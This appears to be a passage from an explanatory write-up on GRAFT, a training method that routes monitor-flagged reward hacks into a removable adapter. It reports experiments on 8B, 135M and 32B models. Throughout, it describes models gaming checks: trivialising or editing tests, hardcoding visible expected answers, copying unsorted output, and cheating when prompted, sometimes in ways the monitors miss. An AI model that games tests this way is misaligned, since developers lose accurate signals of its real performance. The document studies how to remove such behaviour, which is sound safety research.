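A monitor, here a simple rule that recognises only some kinds of hack, determines which adapter may change:

| Attempt | Active adapters | Adapters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget |
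| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Anchor task | Retain | Retain |

The anchor tasks train the model without the forget adapter, which is how the developer will deploy it. In the 8B experiment, these tasks were programming problems that the model couldn't hack, and they made up 64 of every 1,088 attempts. At the end of training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Flagging an attempt doesn't lower its reward. Ward and colleagues doubled the forget adapter's update on flagged attempts to make up for the update that the retain adapter didn't receive. Without this correction, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than other successful attempts, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

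They also changed the average that training compares each attempt with. Suppose the model attempts a puzzle 16 times and produces 8 flagged hacks with a reward of 1, 4 honest solutions with a reward of 1, and 4 failures with a reward of 0. The average reward over all 16 is 0.75, so the honest solutions score +0.25 and the failures −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from the eight unflagged attempts, whose average score is −0.25, so training would mostly push it away from what the model had just done. If the average covers only unflagged attempts, it is 0.5, and the scores become +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero.

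### Removing an adapter that was trained without routing

With both adapters on, the trained 8B model hacked by making the test pass trivially, which the monitor could recognise. These are the results after the forget adapter was gone, with the solve rate measured on puzzles where hacking was impossible:

| Model | Puzzles solved (%) | Attempts that hacked (%) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 | 4.7 | – |
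| GRAFT | 79.2 | 1.6 | 8 |
| GRAFT without anchor tasks | 77.8 | 0.4 | 3 |

The model therefore kept a large gain in honest problem-solving and hacked less than it had before training.

This result alone doesn't show that routing put the hacking in the forget adapter. Together, the two adapters hold everything the model learned in this training, so deleting either one takes the model part of the way back to its original state, in which it rarely hacked. Perhaps deleting any adapter would have reduced the hacking.

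Ward and colleagues tested this with a control that had the same two adapters but no routing, so every attempt, flagged or not, could change both. They still removed one adapter at the end. The resulting model hacked on about 22% of attempts, compared with 1.6% for GRAFT. Since both methods deleted an adapter of the same size from the same kind of model, the hacking became separable because routing had controlled which examples could change which adapter.

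The model probably kept hacking after one adapter was removed because, without routing, both adapters had learned from the same hacks. Removing GPT-2's name-mover heads posed a similar problem because their backups remained.

The form of the adapters mattered as well. Ward and colleagues found weaker localisation with low-rank adapters (LoRA), the kind that did about as well as GRAM's own modules. Two such adapters both add to the same weight matrix W. In the extreme case where each can be any matrix, the model uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the error L depends only on the sum, so

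∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂

Every unflagged example then changes both adapters in exactly the same way. Ward and colleagues expect real low-rank adapters to show a weaker version of this effect. Their MLP adapters have separate neurons, so the same example can affect each adapter differently.

The 8B experiment with GRAFT shows that a developer can keep flagged hacks out of the retain adapter without driving the model towards other hacks. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged hacks instead, the model that looked best by the measures a developer could see hacked on 28% of attempts. But GRAFT's low hack rate is only weak evidence of where an unflagged hack would have been stored, because the retain adapter had few to learn from. Kinds of hack that the monitor couldn't recognise never became common in training, probably because the model was already earning the reward with a kind the monitor could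 recognise.

### What the removed adapter contains

Ward and colleagues also ran the model with only the forget adapter switched on, which tests whether that adapter is sufficient for hacking, and they describe hacking as localised there. But the adapter probably affects more than hacking. Honest solutions change both adapters, so some of the wanted skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is switched off. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one reason GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a reward penalty does.

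Tests on two other sets of programming problems give a better idea of what the adapter had learned. The models had trained on the number puzzles, and both sets let them edit the tests. The table shows the percentage of attempts that hacked:

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7 | 39.6 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.2 | 9.9 |
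| Control without routing, one adapter removed | 3.0 | 24.5 |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters hacked mostly by writing the visible tests' expected answers directly into its program. It can't have practised this on the number puzzles, where it isn't possible. Removing the forget adapter removed this hack too, so the adapter must have learned something broader than "replace the test". The control again kept much of the hacking.

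It is unclear how much broader the effect is. Ward and colleagues tried five more versions of the prompts that looked less like the training tasks. In one, hacking stayed high, at 40.6% with both adapters on, compared with 12.3% for the original model. In the other four, hacking stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's rate, and removing the forget adapter lowered performance on the intended tasks by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter was contributing useful skill and almost no hacking. Its label is accurate for the training environment and some similar settings, much as the name "Donkey Kong transistor" depended on which games the experimenters chose.

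### Small models and unflagged hacks

Six simpler environments, with a 135-million-parameter model, provide a harder test. In one, the model had to sort a list of numbers but could also earn reward by copying the list unsorted. In another, it answered questions about cities and earned extra reward for adding unnecessary emphatic words. The monitor again missed some forms of each hack.

In some of these environments, unflagged hacks kept appearing throughout training and could change both adapters. Of all the methods tested, GRAFT still had the lowest overall rate of hacking after removal, so its effect extended beyond the labelled examples. On average, it also improved on the original model at the intended tasks. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise, removal often reduced hacking considerably.

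The method doesn't always work. In the number-adding environment, Ward and colleagues swapped which form of hack the monitor could detect. The newly flagged form had appeared in about 3% of answers at the start of training, compared with about 12% for the form flagged before. After the swap, the model hacked about 60% of the time even without its forget adapter. The method can work with incomplete labels only if what the forget adapter learns from the labelled hacks carries over to the unlabelled ones.

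Another failure occurs because the model produces its own training data. In a version of the sorting task without an instruction about the output format, the model with both adapters came to copy the list every time, even where copying earned nothing, so the retain adapter had no honest attempts left to learn from. A virology module can't cause this problem in pretraining, because the general text stays in the training data however much virology the module learns.

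The small models also needed separate training in the deployed configuration. Without anchor tasks, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the original model's level in another, because the retain adapter had learned to rely on the forget adapter.

### Learning from recorded solutions

The largest experiment used Qwen3-32B and no reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained the model to imitate other models' recorded solutions to programming tasks in a computer terminal. Half of the recordings were hacks, and a fifth of those were labelled. Out of every 100 recordings, 10 were labelled hacks, which changed only the forget adapter. Nearly all of the other 90, which included 40 unlabelled hacks, changed both adapters.

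They then gave each model 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told it to look for ways to cheat. With an adapter removed, GRAFT's model cheated on none of them. The original model cheated on roughly 30%, as did a model trained with every hack filtered out. The control without routing, which also had an adapter removed, cheated on roughly 80%.

Without the prompt, the control cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, as most methods did, and solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. A developer who tested only ordinary behaviour would have concluded that removing an arbitrary adapter was enough. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which other interventions similarly seemed to remove misbehaviour, but it reappeared in particular contexts.

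GRAFT's cheating rate of zero is surprising because deleting one adapter can't fully explain it. With both adapters deleted, the original model remains, and it cheats on 30% of tasks when told to. The retain adapter must therefore be lowering the rate. Perhaps it learned to suppress cheating because it trained on honest solutions beside an adapter that made cheating more likely. If so, the result comes partly from deleting one adapter and partly from a new tendency in the other. Ward and colleagues add that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't always desirable, and they treat the result only as evidence of how strongly GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

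It is also unclear why the unlabelled hacks had so little effect on the retain adapter. The cause may be absorption, where the forget adapter already has features for hacking and takes most of each further update. Or the forget adapter may make hacks so predictable that they leave little error for either adapter to learn from. To separate these explanations, Ward and colleagues first trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on everything else. This did worse than GRAFT, so a fixed adapter that predicts hacks isn't the whole explanation. But they call their evidence for absorption weak, since update sizes differed less clearly between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

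The 32B experiment had one training run per method. Its labelled hacks were a random sample of all the hacks, so the result has the same limitation as GRAM's test with randomly missing labels.

### Dependence on the set-up

Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalising flagged hacks was known to backfire, and did not measure how often it backfires in practice. When they made only half the number puzzles hackable, every method reached about the same solve rate. One simpler method, which tells the model to hack during training and drops the instruction afterwards, also matched GRAFT's low rate of hacking. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

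The separation is also between two added adapters, not between parts of the original network, which stayed frozen. Anything that network had already learned about cheating therefore remains after the removal. GRAFT can separate a new unwanted behavior from a new skill, but it doesn't locate unwanted behavior that a model already has.

Anchor tasks may be the hardest part to supply, because a developer needs related tasks that are free or nearly free of hacks. If good ones exist, the developer could also train on them alone. A model trained only on the unhackable programming problems solved 75% of HumanEval, compared with 69% for GRAFT, and did not hack more than the original model. GRAFT did about as well on the number puzzles without anchor tasks, so they can't explain its gain there. But in one set of small-model experiments that used unhackable prompts as anchors, Ward and colleagues could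 not rule out that the model had learned most of the wanted skill from the anchors.
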